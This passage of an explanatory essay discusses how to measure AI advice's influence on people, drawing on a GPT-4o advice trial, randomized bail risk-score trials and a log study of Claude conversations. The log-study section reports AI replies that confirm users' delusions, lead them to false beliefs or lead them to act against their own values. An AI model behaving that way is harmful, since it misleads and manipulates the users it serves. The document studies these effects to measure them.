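*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a comparison, which the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 UK residents. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the AI model GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

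The control group also got advice, because the model tended to make suggestions even when people were only chatting about hobbies. The 16-point difference is therefore between two kinds of AI advice, and it does not show how many people did something they would not otherwise have done. For example, someone who already planned to walk to work can truthfully say that she followed the model's advice to walk more.

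A stronger test would generate advice for every participant but show it to only half of them. Weeks later, both groups would say whether they had done the specific things the model recommended.

Luettgau and colleagues also point out that people may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A follow-up on the kettle could avoid this problem by checking the date on the factory order.

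People said they followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice. More than 60 per cent said they had followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, as did 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems. Giving the model details about the person raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

Following the advice brought no detectable lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue reported slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the groups did not differ at the follow-up.

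A survey of satisfied users would have given a different impression. People who said they had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not, and they reported greater improvements in well-being. But both patterns were just as clear in the hobby group, and participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

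The trial covered one conversation with one model, and software blocked any reply it flagged as harmful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations, some used one with access to their survey answers, and the rest used one with no information about them. People's views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. But every group used an AI, so part of that change might come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

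### Judges with and without a risk score

Courts are a good place to study influence because they record every decision and often what happened next. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment gives the person risk scores based on age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. This system is far simpler than a language model, but the judge, like a user of AI-generated analysis, must decide whether to follow the recommendation.

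From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so which cases came with the scores and recommendation was effectively random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the scores and recommendation, and in 705 of 948 with them.

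In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues compared the decisions with the recommendations in a slightly updated version of the same data. The last two rows of the table follow from their counts.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a signature bond | 75% | 74% |
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
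| Required cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Required cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 43% | 52% |

The score made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and the two effects cancelled out in the total. A firm that counted only how many products its managers launched could miss an AI model's influence in the same way. Measuring only how often the judge agreed with the recommendations would have overstated the score's influence, because the judge would have agreed with about 70 per cent of them without seeing them.

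It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. Suppose a decision is wrong if the judge requires bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or grants a signature bond to someone who then commits a new offence. We can observe only the second kind of mistake, because nobody sees how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

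Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment solves part of it. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If more of them receive signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must be facing bail there. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate:

difference in error rates = change in (bond and new offence) − change in (bond and no new offence)

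In the early data, 21.3 per cent of all cases with the score ended in a signature bond and a new offence, compared with 22.4 per cent of those without it. Signature bonds with no new offence made up 53.1 per cent of cases with the score and 52.4 per cent of those without it. The error rate was therefore just under two points lower with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

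*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new offence, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the score was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But the rate of new offences was 28 per cent with the score and 27 per cent without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not detectably change either.

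Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score was poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones, and bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If they are right, even a much better score could have done little good, because the bail decision had little effect on the outcomes.

The same group of researchers ran a similar trial in Utah, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 9,855 cases, judges required no cash bail in about 18 per cent of cases without the score and 24 per cent with it. The score was usually more lenient than the judges, so its influence ran mostly in one direction and shows up even in a simple count of decisions. *Triage Score* also criticises risk scores for predicting only what will happen if the judge doesn't intervene, when the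 judge needs to know what difference bail would make.

The effects seem similarly small in other courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial rulings and sentencing.

A hospital could use the same design for an AI diagnostic aid. Its software would save each doctor's provisional diagnosis and orders, run the aid for every patient, and show the output for a random half. Doctors often revise orders when test results arrive, so the hospital would use the other half to estimate how many orders change without the aid's output. It would then have to follow the patients to learn whether the extra changes helped. It might also need to randomize whole clinics, because a doctor who learns something from the aid about one patient may apply it to the next.

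### What conversation logs can show

AI companies hold records of far more conversations than any experiment could produce. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

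Disempowerment is only one kind of influence. If an accurate analysis persuades the manager to postpone the kettle, it has changed her decision without disempowering her. The low rates in the study therefore don't mean that Claude rarely changes people's minds.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which depends on what happens in the conversation. An AI that confirms a user's delusion creates this potential whether or not the user believes the AI. They found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in about 8 per cent.

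They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent.

The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because a user may act on advice and never return to the conversation, or never realise that anything went wrong. That is plausible, but other errors would make the figures too high. A user who tells Claude it has opened her eyes may have held the belief for years, and one who says she sent a message may not have done so.

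Another AI model classified the conversations, and its mistakes matter a great deal because the events are so rare. It found 18 cases in every 100,000 conversations (0.018 per cent). If it wrongly flagged just 10 conversations in 100,000, more than half of those cases would be false alarms. In the researchers' tests, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

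Users' ratings don't reliably show how a conversation affected them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but remained high when they had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them. Users who leave ratings may also not be typical.

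In the kettle example, a log would show when the manager opened the analysis, what it recommended and what she asked next, but not whether she had already spoken to the factory or what she told her director the following day. The log is more useful for ruling out influence than for establishing it. If she signed the order on Monday and first opened the analysis on Tuesday, the analysis can't have changed the order.

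To learn more, someone has to connect the log to other evidence. In its June 2026 report on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it previously could not see Claude's impact outside users' sessions. In April 2026 it launched a survey asking people how AI was changing their work. A survey can cover effects outside the conversation, but it again has the problems of self-report. A firm can do better by comparing its logs with dated orders, budgets and minutes.

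### Consent and privacy

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing one conversation at a time. If the manager asked about the launch in January and returned in March to describe how it went, they would treat the two conversations as unrelated. Anthropic also keeps conversations for only a limited period, which makes it harder to trace slow changes in what people believe.

Protecting users' privacy can make mistakes harder to find. In the pilot that included the Stanford team, three outside research groups used software that had Claude answer their questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic explains that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there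 produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also describes limited access to comprehensive, ethically obtained data as an obstacle. It combines two studies that differ in how closely they reflect real use and in how much the researchers control.

Researchers running experiments can ask participants for consent directly, but telling them everything in advance may change how they behave. Akbulut and colleagues presented their survey of personal details as an eligibility check, although they later gave some people's answers to the model that advised them. At the end, the researchers told all participants which version each of them had used and explained the study's purpose. Participants could then have all their data removed, including their conversations.

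An employer faces a harder problem, because staff may not feel free to refuse. Managers who know their director can read their prompts may also stop asking the questions that reveal doubt. The firm can reduce both problems by collecting less. To measure a change in the launch decision, it needs the choice, the probability and the time of each record, but not the conversation. Software on the manager's computer could compare her drafts with the analysis and send only the score. Someone outside her chain of command could hold the data and report results only for groups.

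The firm should ask managers for consent before it randomly chooses who sees the analysis. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the result may not apply to all managers, but the participants who see the analysis will still be comparable with those who don't. If managers can delete their records afterwards, the firm should report how many in each group did so. The comparison would be misleading if, for example, those who had followed bad advice were the most likely to delete their records.
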